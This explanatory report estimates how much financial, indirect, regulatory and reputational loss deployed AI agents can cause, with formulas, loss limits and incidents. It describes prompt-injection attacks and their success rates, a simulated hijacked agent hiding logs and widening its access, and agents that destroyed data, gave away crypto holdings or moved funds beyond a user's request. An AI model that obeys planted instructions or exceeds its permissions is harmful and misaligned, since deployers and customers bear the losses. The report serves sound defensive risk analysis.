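# How much harm a deployed AI agent can do: direct, indirect, regulatory and reputational loss

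## What damage potential means, and the four kinds of loss

The damage potential of an AI agent is the largest loss that could plausibly follow from a failure of the agent in a given use, however likely that failure is. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools, moving money or changing records, with limited human review of each step. Because review is limited, the size of a possible loss needs to be estimated separately from its probability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares agents with the credit models that banks have used for decades. Unlike an agent, which takes the action itself, a credit model produces a number that a person or another system then decides how to use, so there is usually time for review between a wrong estimate and a loss. The paper, written by two Federal Reserve researchers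 in a personal capacity, lists customer operations, payments, software deployment and data handling among the jobs that companies now give to agents.

The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business. This is close to the legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which covers any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The developer, which builds the underlying model, is usually a different company. A use case is one agent doing one job with a given set of permissions, customers and safeguards. If the same model answers questions about parcels for one retailer and issues refunds for another, those are two use cases with very different damage potentials.

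Damage potential counts losses to the deployer, so it leaves out harm to other people that the deployer never pays for, and this harm can be large. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies file with the US securities regulator. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

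### Damage potential, probability and expected loss

In a hypothetical example, one agent handles refunds for a shop and overpays a customer by $50 about a thousand times a year. Another pays a manufacturer's suppliers and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of sending $50 million to a fraudster, with no way to recover it. The expected loss, which is the expected number of failures a year multiplied by their average cost, is about $50,000 a year for both.

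The two deployers are in very different positions all the same. If the overpayments are independent of one another, then even the worst year in a thousand brings only about 1,100 of them, or $55,000, and the shop can budget for that as a cost of doing business. The worst year in a thousand for the manufacturer costs $50 million and may finish the company. (Independence matters here. If one fault made the refund agent overpay every customer, the shop's damage potential would be far above $55,000.)

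The product of probability and damage hides this difference, and a lot of practical guidance uses the product. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of a 2003 security guide, gives the formula "Risk = Probability * Damage Potential" with both factors on a scale of 1 to 10, and its worked example shows a near-certain nuisance and a very unlikely catastrophe both scoring 10. Two decades earlier Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had already objected that these are "clearly not the same thing at all". They define risk as a complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage:

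R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

where sᵢ describes scenario i, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. In a footnote they strike out the probabilities and call what remains, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, the hazard. Expected loss is the sum of all the products pᵢxᵢ. Damage potential is the largest plausible xᵢ in the hazard. Neither figure can stand in for the other, and Kaplan and Garrick would accept neither as a full statement of the risk, since in their view a single number is too small for that. The EU AI Act is less particular. Its Article 3 calls risk a "combination" of the probability and the severity of harm and leaves open how to combine them.

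Formulas for AI in finance also measure only average losses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. This is useful for deciding how much automation to allow, but it leaves out the worst case. Nagaraj and Lee start with a similar product of the probability of a harmful action, its severity, which falls with recoverability (the chance that someone detects the action in time and undoes it), and its blast radius (the accounts, records, systems or money it can reach). But they argue that the more serious question is how large losses can get beyond the average. In their simulation of a customer-service agent with no safeguards, the average session costs $1,775, while one session in a thousand costs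 $373,084 or more, about 210 times as much. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the ratio is not a forecast, but it shows how poorly an average can indicate the size of the largest losses.

The definition includes the word "plausibly" because anyone with enough imagination can make a worst case as bad as they like. The word sets a rough minimum probability. Bank supervisors handle the same problem in stress tests, which, as Nagaraj and Lee describe them, put a bank through scenarios that are severe but plausible. For an agent, a workable standard is that somebody can trace the scenario step by step through permissions the agent actually holds. Even then, damage potential is only half of a risk estimate. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard document for a risk analysis method known as FAIR (factor analysis of information risk), warns that an analyst who cites only worst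 cases has dropped probability from the analysis and is no longer analysing risk. To decide how much to spend on preventing a loss, a deployer also needs to estimate its probability.

Damage potential also differs from the risk that remains after safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick write risk as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat as for the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, but crossing it in the liner is a small risk. With agents, some safeguards make a loss less likely, and others limit its size. Suppose the manufacturer hires a reviewer who stops nine bad payments in ten. The chance of losing the $50 million falls from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000 a year. The damage potential is still $50 million, because the reviewer can miss the payment that causes that loss. Suppose instead that the bank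 enforces a limit of $100,000 a day on the agent's payments and the manufacturer checks its account every evening. Bad payments are as likely as they were without the reviewer, but the damage potential drops to roughly $100,000.

Since a use case includes its safeguards, adding the daily limit creates a new use case with a new figure. This often causes confusion when people compare estimates. The Open Group notes that some analysts use "risk" for the worst case before controls and "exposure" for what is left afterwards, and says an analyst can work out both. Readers can interpret a damage-potential figure only if it comes with a list of the safeguards that the estimator assumed could not fail.

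### The four kinds of loss

Suppose the pricing agent of an online retailer lists a $900 laptop at $9, and the retailer ships 400 of them before anyone notices.

Direct loss is the money or assets the deployer loses through the agent's action itself, plus the cost of stopping the action and repairing the damage. Here it is $356,400 in missing revenue and the staff time spent correcting the price list.

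Indirect loss is second-order loss from disruption to customers, partners or markets, whether or not the cause becomes known. If the retailer closes its site for a day to find the fault, shoppers buy elsewhere, and independent merchants who sell through the site may move some stock to a competitor.

Regulatory loss covers fines, remediation ordered by an authority, restrictions on business, court awards and settlements. The retailer would incur it if a consumer authority fined it for cancelling the orders it had not yet shipped.

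Reputational loss happens when people who learn of the failure change how they deal with the deployer. Shoppers who never tried to buy a laptop read about the episode and decide not to trust the site with their card details.

Three questions are enough to classify most losses. The first is whether an authority, a court or a legal claim made the deployer pay. If so, the loss is regulatory. This question comes first because fines, like lost trust, usually depend on an outsider finding out, so the later questions would not separate regulatory from reputational loss. The second is whether the agent's action itself took the money or disruption to other people did. The laptops left the warehouse because of the agent's price, so that loss is direct, while the sales lost when shoppers found the site closed came from disruption. The third is whether the loss would have occurred if the incident had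 stayed secret. The shoppers who found the site closed would have gone elsewhere anyway, so that loss is indirect. The loss caused by the news story would not have occurred, so it is reputational.

Safety researchers often classify agent failures differently. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for agent safety and security, puts direct and indirect monetary loss in one category and groups reputational harm with damage to personal relationships in another. That works for labelling what an agent did wrong, but a deployer's finance department needs to separate direct from indirect loss, because direct loss shows up in the accounts within days and indirect loss may never appear there as a separate item.

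The secrecy question is harder to apply than it looks, especially to customers who leave after an outage. For example, an agent with access to a booking company's live database deletes a table, the service is down for two days, and some customers cancel. The outage can't be kept secret from the customers it affects, so the thought experiment has to keep only the cause secret. The question becomes which customers would still have left after two days of downtime if nobody had known that an agent deleted the table.

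A customer who needed a booking that afternoon and signed up with a rival is an indirect loss, because they would have left even if the cause of the outage had stayed secret. The loss is reputational if a customer did not use the service that week but cancelled after reading that the company lets software delete its records. Between these cases are customers who sat through the outage, knew nothing of its cause, and concluded that the company was unreliable. The Open Group's wording for reputation loss would cover them, since it depends on an outsider's perception that the organisation offers less value. Under the secrecy question they count as indirect, because they would have left knowing only what the outage did to them. That choice is open to dispute, but it gives an answer a company can check against its own records.

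Suppose 10,000 customers experienced the outage and 90,000 did not, and that 1% of customers leave in a normal month. In the month after the news breaks, 6% of the first group and 3% of the second leave. If nothing else changed that month, the news caused the extra two percentage points in the second group, which is 1,800 departures. If the news had the same effect on the first group, it caused another 200 there, and the remaining 300 extra departures are indirect loss. Reputational loss would then account for 2,000 of the 2,300 extra departures, although the company's records would show all of them as cancellations following an outage. The true reputational share is higher if the news had more effect on the first group, which is likely because people who had just lost two days of service probably paid more attention to the story.

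Refunds need a convention because the same payment could be counted as either a direct or a regulatory loss. Court awards and settlements count as regulatory loss, and refunds that the deployer pays voluntarily count as direct loss. For example, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of real AI incidents, describes the US$482 that the airline owed as a "direct financial loss", with legal costs on top. Under the convention, both the US$482 and the legal costs are regulatory losses. Had the airline refunded the passenger when he first complained, the US$482 would have been a direct loss and there would have been no legal costs. The convention is somewhat arbitrary, but it prevents double counting and groups together the sums that depend on law and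 enforcement. Whether the four totals can be added is a separate problem, since one kind of loss can trigger or hide another.

### Where the terms come from

These distinctions all have precedents. The phrase "damage potential" comes from DREAD, the threat-rating scheme in Microsoft's guide. FAIR separates primary from secondary loss. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes a risk-rating method with four business-impact factors. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets), part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, contains the definition of operational risk that banks use. Some of the four kinds of loss fit these schemes better than others.

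| | Direct | Indirect | Regulatory | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (DREAD) | Damage to the system, with no money figure | Absent | Absent | Optional extra question |
| The Open Group (FAIR) | Mostly primary loss | Sales lost during an outage: primary. Customers who leave afterwards: secondary | "Fines and judgments", including settlements | "Reputation", usually secondary |
| OWASP | "Financial damage" | No factor of its own | "Non-compliance" | "Reputation damage" |
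| Basel Committee | Inside the definition | Not named | Inside, as legal risk | Outside |

DREAD stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison course text *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), the scheme began with Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and reached the public in a 2003 book by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. Damage potential in DREAD covers only technical harm, and the number of people affected is scored separately. In Microsoft's table, a flaw that lets an attacker run as administrator scores 3, the maximum, while a leak of sensitive information scores 2 and a leak of trivial information scores 1.

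The user then adds the five scores, and a total of 12 to 15 is a high risk while 5 to 7 is a low one. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control but is obscure, hard to exploit, hard to repeat and limited to a few users scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is low. A leak of trivial information with top marks on everything else scores 13, which is high. The scheme that gave damage potential its name can therefore rank a rare but ruinous flaw below a trivial one. Microsoft has replaced DREAD internally and retired the page, but according to the Wisconsin text, various companies and government bodies still use it.

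FAIR comes closest to the fourfold split. An analyst first counts primary loss, which follows directly from the harmful act, and then secondary loss, which follows when customers, regulators, shareholders or others react against the organisation. FAIR sorts these losses into six forms: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. Its distinction between primary and secondary loss doesn't match the one between direct and indirect loss used here. Revenue that a retailer loses while its website is down is a productivity loss and normally primary in FAIR, but it counts here as indirect because it is lost through customers who could not buy. In The Open Group's example of a data breach at a payment processor, the credit monitoring that the company voluntarily offers victims is a secondary loss, but it would be direct under the convention on refunds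 used here.

The idea behind the secrecy question also comes from FAIR. The Open Group treats detection by an outside party as a yes-or-no condition for every outside reaction, because customers, regulators and lawyers cannot hurt an organisation over an event they have not connected to it. The secrecy question uses this condition only to distinguish between two groups of lost customers.

OWASP has testers score financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violation, each on a scale up to 9, and ranks this business impact above technical impact. Privacy violation, which counts the people whose data an attacker could expose, has no counterpart among the four kinds of loss. It becomes a loss to the deployer later, through a fine, a compensation award or a lost customer. OWASP has no separate factor for customers and markets. It lists "loss of major accounts" as a level of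 reputation damage, so the outage example would count entirely under that factor.

OWASP's usual method averages the factor scores, which dilutes extreme scores much as DREAD's sum does. An exploit that bankrupts the company scores 9 for financial damage, but if the other three factors get their lowest scores (1, 2 and 3), the business impact averages 3.75, a medium rating. OWASP does allow testers to weight the factors, or to skip the calculation and identify the factor that drives the result, and its page begins by referring readers to more mature methods.

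The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, which a footnote extends to fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements. This is the precedent for counting settlements with regulatory loss. The definition excludes strategic and reputational risk, and the Committee's examples of operational losses (fines, penalties, settlements and the cost of replacing damaged assets) do not include lost business. Loss records that follow the definition combine misdirected payments with legal settlements but omit losses from customers who lost trust. For anyone using banking figures to judge an agent, a total from such records is therefore the minimum a comparable failure would cost a deployer.

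## How high the loss can go: reach, speed, detection and reversibility

### Possible, plausible and probable maximum

Suppose the manufacturer whose agent pays suppliers has $80 million in its account on the busiest day of the month and can overdraw by another $40 million. The largest possible loss is $120 million, but how much of that is plausible depends on the agent's permissions. If staff enter the suppliers' bank details and the agent only releases payments, a fraudster has to trick the staff into entering a false account, and one diverted invoice of $50 million is a reasonable worst case. If the agent can also edit the bank details, one forged email could redirect the whole day's payments, and a loss of $120 million becomes plausible.

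Property insurers make a similar distinction for fires. They usually estimate a probable maximum loss, meaning the largest loss to expect if the main protections work, and a higher figure for the case where they fail. If a warehouse worth $40 million has a fire wall down the middle, the two figures might be $20 million and $40 million. For hurricanes and earthquakes, probable maximum loss usually means a quantile, such as the loss an insurer expects to exceed in only one year out of 250. Damage potential is closer to the fire version, because it starts from a scenario and a list of protections that the estimator assumes will hold.

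The severe but plausible scenarios in bank stress tests work in a similar way, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents call for a reverse stress test, which starts from the institution's failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. They argue this because nobody can list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. For the manufacturer, this means picking a loss it could not survive, perhaps $30 million, and looking for any combination of permissions that could produce it.

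The number of sessions also matters, because a loss that is very unlikely in one session can be routine over a year. Even with human review, a session with Nagaraj and Lee's simulated customer-service agent has about a 6.6 in 10,000 chance of ending in an irreversible loss. At a million sessions a year, that comes to about 660 such losses. A deployer should therefore judge which losses are plausible across all of a year's sessions.

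### Losses with no natural maximum

Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events account for much of the total. The usual curves for such losses have no upper end, so a statistician might object that there is no largest plausible loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insuring agents, uses such a curve for failures in financial work, with a median loss of about $163,000 and a mean of about $501,000. One loss in a thousand exceeds roughly $17 million, and one in a million exceeds roughly $200 million. Any maximum taken from this curve therefore depends on the probability chosen as the cutoff.

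For direct loss, the objection is weaker than it seems. An insurer uses such a curve because it covers many customers and doesn't know which of them will have the next failure. For a single deployment, the account balance and payment settings can limit the loss. If the bank refuses to send more than $100,000 a day, the part of the curve above that amount doesn't apply to one day's payments. Xu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion for insurers. They anchor their curve to a trading failure that cost more than $460 million and say that an insurer must cap or reinsure losses of this kind.

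The objection does hold for losses that software can't cap, such as court awards and lost customers. An estimate of those losses has to name the scenario or quantile behind it, and quantiles can mislead. Nagaraj and Lee compare the 99% quantile, which is the loss that 1% of sessions exceed, with the average loss in that worst 1%. Without safeguards, the quantile is about $17,000 and the average is about $166,000. With safeguards, the quantile drops below their $2,500 limit for an acceptable loss, but the average always stays above it because each irreversible transfer still loses around $80,000. A deployer who treated the 99% quantile as the maximum would wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

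### A ceiling for repeated errors

One kind of failure allows a fairly exact ceiling: the agent makes the same mistake again and again until somebody stops it.

An agent applies the same model and instructions to every case, so if it misapplies a rule once, it will probably misapply it to every similar case. Fifty clerks given the same ambiguous rule would interpret it in several ways, and one of them would probably ask a manager. The agent also works through the night, and the deployer can run many copies at once. Because a model's output is somewhat random, the mistake may not recur every time, but a wrong value in a database affects nearly every case that depends on it.

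The number of faulty actions before the agent stops is the number of actions per hour, times the share that are faulty, times the hours until someone stops it. Multiplying by the loss per faulty action gives the total, unless a hard limit cuts it off first:

ceiling = min(L, r × q × ℓ × t)

where L is the hard limit, r the number of actions per hour, q the faulty share, ℓ the loss per faulty action and t the number of hours until the agent stops.

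For example, the shop's refund agent normally pays about 100 refunds of $50 a day. A supplier changes a delivery code, and the agent starts to treat every delivered parcel as lost. It works through the order history, paying 200 refunds, or $10,000, an hour. If the fault starts at six on Friday evening and nobody checks until nine on Monday morning, t is 63 hours and the loss is $630,000. If the new code affects only a quarter of the parcels, q is 0.25 and the loss is $157,500.

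Now suppose the payment processor refuses to pay out more than $15,000 a day for this agent, three times its normal volume. The fault touches four calendar days, so L is $60,000 and the ceiling falls to that figure. If the fault ran for a month, the same limit would allow about $450,000, so a daily limit needs to be paired with a detection time. Limits also have to leave room for legitimate business. An agent that properly pays out $2 million a day can't work under a $15,000 limit, so limiting its losses depends mostly on fast detection.

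The formula covers only repeated errors. A single mistake, such as one diverted invoice, can lose at most the largest amount that one action can move, or the hard limit if that is lower. To estimate damage potential, an analyst should use bad-case values: a faulty share near 1, the longest gap in supervision that the calendar allows, and as many actions per hour as the systems can process. The agent's usual pace is too low an estimate if a fault can make it run faster.

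The best-known real case, at the trading firm Knight Capital, predates today's agents. In August 2012 the firm installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the system traded wrongly for 45 minutes before staff halted it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the loss at $440 million, almost $10 million a minute, against an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. At that average rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. Srivastava and Sah estimate $74 million for a five-minute halt combined with human approval of unusual orders, but they use a different method, which assumes that 15% of failures would still cause harm. They also infer that the failure had a probability of 0.98 by setting the actual loss equal to an expected loss, which a single event can't justify.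 Speed can multiply an agent's losses in the same way, but the amount per minute doesn't carry over to agents because it depended on the size of the firm's trades and on how prices moved against it.

Their general formula treats detection speed as affecting the probability of harm, not its severity. But they acknowledge that with agents, slow detection also makes the harm larger, because errors accumulate over many actions. The ceiling formula includes this effect directly, so doubling t doubles the loss, up to the hard limit.

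### What counts as a hard limit

L belongs in the formula only if software outside the model enforces it. The model can misapply an instruction in its prompt, such as "never refund more than $15,000 a day", and an attacker can try to override it with other text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore proposes a security design in which a separate gateway checks every action before it runs and the model cannot change the gateway's rules. L also does not count if the agent's credentials let it raise its own payment limit.

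Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, list many controls that can limit losses, including caps on each transaction, caps on how much an agent may do in a given time, and credentials that expire. The paper is a working draft, and its first author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Limits can also be layered. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a sequence that runs from an isolated process, through file and network restrictions, to rate limits and a spending cap. If a fault gets past an inner layer, the outer ones still limit the damage. Huang and Zhou note that tight limits also stop the agent from doing useful work.

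Human approval is a much weaker limit. Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval logs, so an agent whose reviewers accept everything at a glance would be rated as working without approval, whatever its settings. They also suggest a test in which the deployer occasionally inserts a harmless but wrong proposal and records how often reviewers catch it. The catch rate helps estimate expected loss but, as with the manufacturer's reviewer, doesn't lower the damage potential.

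### Expected harm and its three factors

Nagaraj and Lee break down the harm to expect from one session of an agent's work in more detail. They adapt the formula that banks use for loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that the bank would lose and by the amount outstanding:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The first factor grows with the number of steps that the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance that one step is harmless is 1 − h, and the chance that all T steps are harmless is (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

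1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.9% for T = 50 and 9.5% for T = 100, which is slightly less than double. Nagaraj and Lee's formula therefore contradicts their statement that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small. Each extra step adds a little less than the one before, because it can add to the probability only in sessions where all the earlier steps were harmless. The expected number of harmful actions, hT, exactly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10. Harm could still grow faster than the number of steps if an agent gained wider access or became more error-prone during a session, but the formula assumes a constant h.

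Severity is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is recoverability. Recoverability is the probability that someone detects the action in time, multiplied by the probability that they can then undo it. If a company detects 90% of bad changes in time and can reverse 90% of those, ψ is 0.81, and on average 19% of the harm remains.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the blast radius under stress. Banks do something similar with credit lines, since borrowers in trouble tend to draw on money they had left unused. Similarly, an agent may hold permissions it has never needed, and an attacker can use those too.

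A damage-potential figure drops the probability and changes how the analyst sets the other values:

| Input | In expected harm | In damage potential |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per step (h) | Best estimate | Dropped, once the scenario is plausible |
| Steps before review (T) | Raises the probability | Counts only as time for errors to repeat |
| Magnitude | Average | Largest plausible value |
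| Recoverability (ψ) | Average | Zero, unless a tested way of undoing the action lies beyond the agent's reach |
| Blast radius | Typical or stressed reach | Everything the credentials reach, including unused permissions, up to the hard limits |

For example, an energy supplier's agent updates customer accounts. It takes 50 steps a session with h = 0.001, a harmful action typically affects 20 accounts at $300 each, and ψ is 0.81. The expected harm is about $56 a session. If the agent also has a bulk-update tool that covers 40,000 accounts, and nobody notices a harmful update to all of them in time to undo it, the loss is $12 million. Of the inputs to the $56 estimate, only the $300 helps an analyst calculate the $12 million. The analyst also has to look up which accounts the agent's credentials open.

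### Why an attack makes every factor worse

Multiplying the three averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently, and in an attack they worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a banking term for a bank's exposure to a trading partner growing as that partner becomes less able to pay. An attacker who takes control of an agent makes it take harmful actions, suppresses the logs that would reveal them, and uses the agent's access to gain more. As a result, the probability of harm rises, recoverability falls and the blast radius grows in the same session.

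In a simulation of 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, each with 12 consequential steps, attacks hit 3% of the sessions. During an attack, the chance that a step causes financial harm rises from 0.4% to 18%, the unrecovered share of the loss rises from 15% to 75%, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Together these changes make the expected loss from one ordinary, recoverable kind of step about 560 times larger (45 × 5 × 2.5).

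Multiplying the averages of the factors gives an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true average is 2.1 times that. The gap is modest because attacks are rare and each factor's average already includes the attacked sessions. Attacks triggered 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, and one session in a thousand costs at least 210 times the average.

The 98% comes from Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions rather than from data on real attacks, because they built the link between attacks and all three factors into their illustrative simulation. Some evidence supports the first part of the link. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents read, in which all 13 leading models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Nagaraj and Lee offer no comparable data on how far attackers reduce recoverability or widen an agent's reach, and they describe estimating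 such quantities from real deployments as the main unsolved problem.

Their results suggest how to choose a plausible attack scenario. They started with an agent whose safeguards kept its losses within every limit they had set, then made the attacker stronger in various ways. Widening the blast radius alone pushed only the financial loss over its limit. A moderate increase in all the factors at once pushed every loss to 1.5 to 2.3 times its limit. An analyst who imagines one spectacular failure and leaves the other factors at their normal values may therefore underestimate the harm from an ordinary, competent attack.

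### Which actions can be undone

Recoverability depends heavily on the type of action, and two groups have tried to grade actions by it. Xu and colleagues give each action a score for irreversibility from 0 to 1 and use it to multiply everything else in their risk score. An action that scores 0 therefore adds no risk, however many records it touches. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions of agents in finance into twelve classes, which run from reading data to creating other agents, and describe how reversible each class is. A deployer lists the classes that the agent may use and the classes that it may not. Where the two schemes overlap, they mostly agree:

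| Action | Score from Xu and colleagues | Grade from Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 | Not applicable |
| Writing to a file with version history | 0.10 | Reversible |
| Sending an external message | 0.80 | Hard to reverse |
| Committing a payment | 0.90 | Irreversible |
| Running a destructive command | 0.95 | No class of its own |
| Permanently deleting data | 1.00 | No class of its own |
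| Filing a report with a regulator | No score | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Granting credentials to another agent | No score | Amplifying |

Xu and colleagues checked their labels by auditing 300 coding-agent sessions. An expert left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but had seen those labels first, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewers fully accepted the reasoning about losses in only 53.7% of sessions and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

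They also removed each ingredient of the risk score in turn to see how much worse it ranked sessions by their true probability of failure. Without irreversibility, the rank correlation fell from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing blast radius lowered it by less than 1%. The sessions were simulated, and the simulation generated both ingredients from the hidden probability of failure. The result therefore shows how much the score relies on irreversibility, but it includes no data on real losses. Four public cases in which coding agents destroyed data provide better, though limited, evidence. In all four, the agent ran an irreversible command, such as one that wiped a directory. These cases are a biased sample, because people rarely report a deletion that they quickly undid.

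The score of 0 for reading understates the potential damage, because nobody can retrieve a customer list once a stranger has a copy. Hsu and colleagues note that their grade for reading does not cover leaks and theft. They record the sensitivity of the data separately, so an agent that can only read may still count as high-risk. A leak usually takes two actions, one that reads the data and one that sends it somewhere, and grading each action on its own misses the combination.

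Amplifying actions, such as changing permissions or creating another agent, may cause no loss at the time, but they expand what later actions can reach. If an agent can grant itself access to the payroll system, the analyst has to count payroll as already within its blast radius.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the systems around the agent. Xu and colleagues score a deletion at 0.70 if the data can be restored and at 1.00 if it can't, and they advise deployers to override the default scores to suit their backups and approval steps. A backup should lower the estimate of potential damage only if the agent can't delete it and somebody has tested restoring from it. Deployers can also make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. Hsu and colleagues grade a trade with a cancellation window as partially reversible, and a bank that holds an agent's transfers overnight gives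 staff a chance to cancel them.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that if the losses from actions that remain irreversible are large enough, no amount of spending on detection and recovery can bring the worst losses within an acceptable limit. Only prevention, which means making the action impossible, can do that. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. This is often false, since a person who approves payments in advance does stop some bad ones. But the worst-case conclusion holds without this assumption, because that person can still miss the largest bad payment. A cap on the size of each transfer is a partial form of prevention, because it makes every payment above the cap impossible.

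### Bounds on reach when agents delegate

The blast radius is harder to work out when an agent passes parts of its job to other agents, because each of them may hold its own permissions. In Muruaga's design, a gateway computes a scope and a blast-radius budget for every agent in such a chain. The scope is the set of resources the agent may use. A sub-agent's scope includes only resources that are in both the delegating agent's scope and the scope of the sub-agent's own role. Its budget ceiling can't exceed that of the agent above it, and whatever the chain has already used counts against it.

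Each resource has a blast score between 0 and 1, which combines how many people or systems it affects (weight 0.4), how irreversible the damage would be (0.4) and how sensitive the data is (0.2). In Muruaga's illustrative scores a calendar entry gets 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. An agent can reach a resource only if it lies within its scope and its score is no higher than the budget that remains. In symbols, the reachable set for agent i is

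BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}

where Rᵢ is the set of resources in its scope, βᵢ its budget ceiling and cᵢ the amount already spent.

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.1. It can reach anything in its scope with a score up to 0.8, so it can send an external email but can't access the production database. Muruaga's default cuts the ceiling by 30% at each handover, so a sub-agent gets a ceiling of 0.63. Subtracting the 0.1 already used leaves a limit of 0.53, so the sub-agent can edit the team document but can't open the customer record.

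The theorem is that the reachable set never grows from one agent to the next. The set is limited by scope and remaining budget, and neither can grow. Each scope is an overlap with the previous one, and the budget ceiling never rises while spending never falls. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can therefore reach no more than the agent that delegated to it could. When estimating potential damage, an analyst can use the first agent's reach as an upper bound for the whole chain, provided that the gateway itself stays secure.

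The bound covers which resources an agent can reach, but it doesn't measure loss in money. A deployer can't tell from a database's score of 0.88 whether losing the database would cost $50,000 or $50 million, and the weights are a matter of judgement. The budget also resets each session, so an attacker can do more than one session's budget allows by spreading the work over several sessions.

Muruaga tested the whole design on simulated office, banking, travel and chat jobs. The design also blocks dangerous combinations of actions and checks whether an action fits the user's task. To represent a model that an attacker fully controls, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step. The design reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero, of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of harmful changes to records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.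 With simulated human approval for high-impact actions, the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points.

The zero depends on the deployer listing every dangerous combination. On another set of tests, removing one pair of actions from the list let 39.9% of data-theft attempts succeed. An analyst can leave an attack out of the worst case only if the gateway makes it impossible, so most attacks that need only one permitted action should stay in. On the same tests, 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm still succeeded with the full list in place, because the design doesn't check the details of a permitted action. If an agent may pay suppliers, it can pay the right supplier ten times the right amount, and only a dollar limit would stop it.

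## Direct financial loss

An agent causes a direct loss when it pays a supplier ten times the amount owed, destroys data or systems, runs up computing bills, or hands assets to somebody who has manipulated it. Each kind of loss depends on a different factor and is limited by a different control.

### Payments, trades and prices

A mistaken payment can lose as much money as the agent is able to send. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent built by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave away its entire holding of one token after a stranger on social media asked it for money to treat a sick uncle. According to the crypto news site SolanaFloor, the agent posted afterwards that it had tried to send $4. Instead, it sent about 53 million tokens, 5% of all that existed. A $100 transfer limit enforced by the wallet software would have kept the loss to $100 or less.

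A public ledger confirms the transfer, but estimates of its value differ. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives the tokens' market value as $441,000, while the crypto site ForkLog valued them at about $250,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. Publicity then raised the price, and the same number of tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

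For an owner who wants cash, the loss is what selling the tokens would have brought in, which was probably much closer to $40,000 than to $441,000. A deployer holding the tokens for customers would have to buy replacements, and buying 5% of the supply could push the price well above the market quote. Strangers had given Lobstar Wilde the tokens, so the loss would be zero in accounts that record assets at cost.

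Underpriced goods raise the same problem. The retailer whose agent sold 400 laptops for $9 instead of $900 took in $356,400 less than the full price. If the retailer paid $700 for each laptop, it lost $276,400 on the sales. The other $80,000 is profit it might never have made, since many of those buyers would not have paid $900. An estimate of damage potential should state whether it includes this missed profit.

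Losses on trades depend on how much capital the agent controls, how far prices move and whether the agent can borrow. An agent that can't borrow can lose at most the capital it controls. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of incidents from the security company Cyera, lists a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days, but doesn't give the amount of capital. It also describes a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one trading position. Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, from the user's ordinary wallet to a wallet for futures trading. The transfer itself lost no money, but it may have exposed the money to losses on futures.

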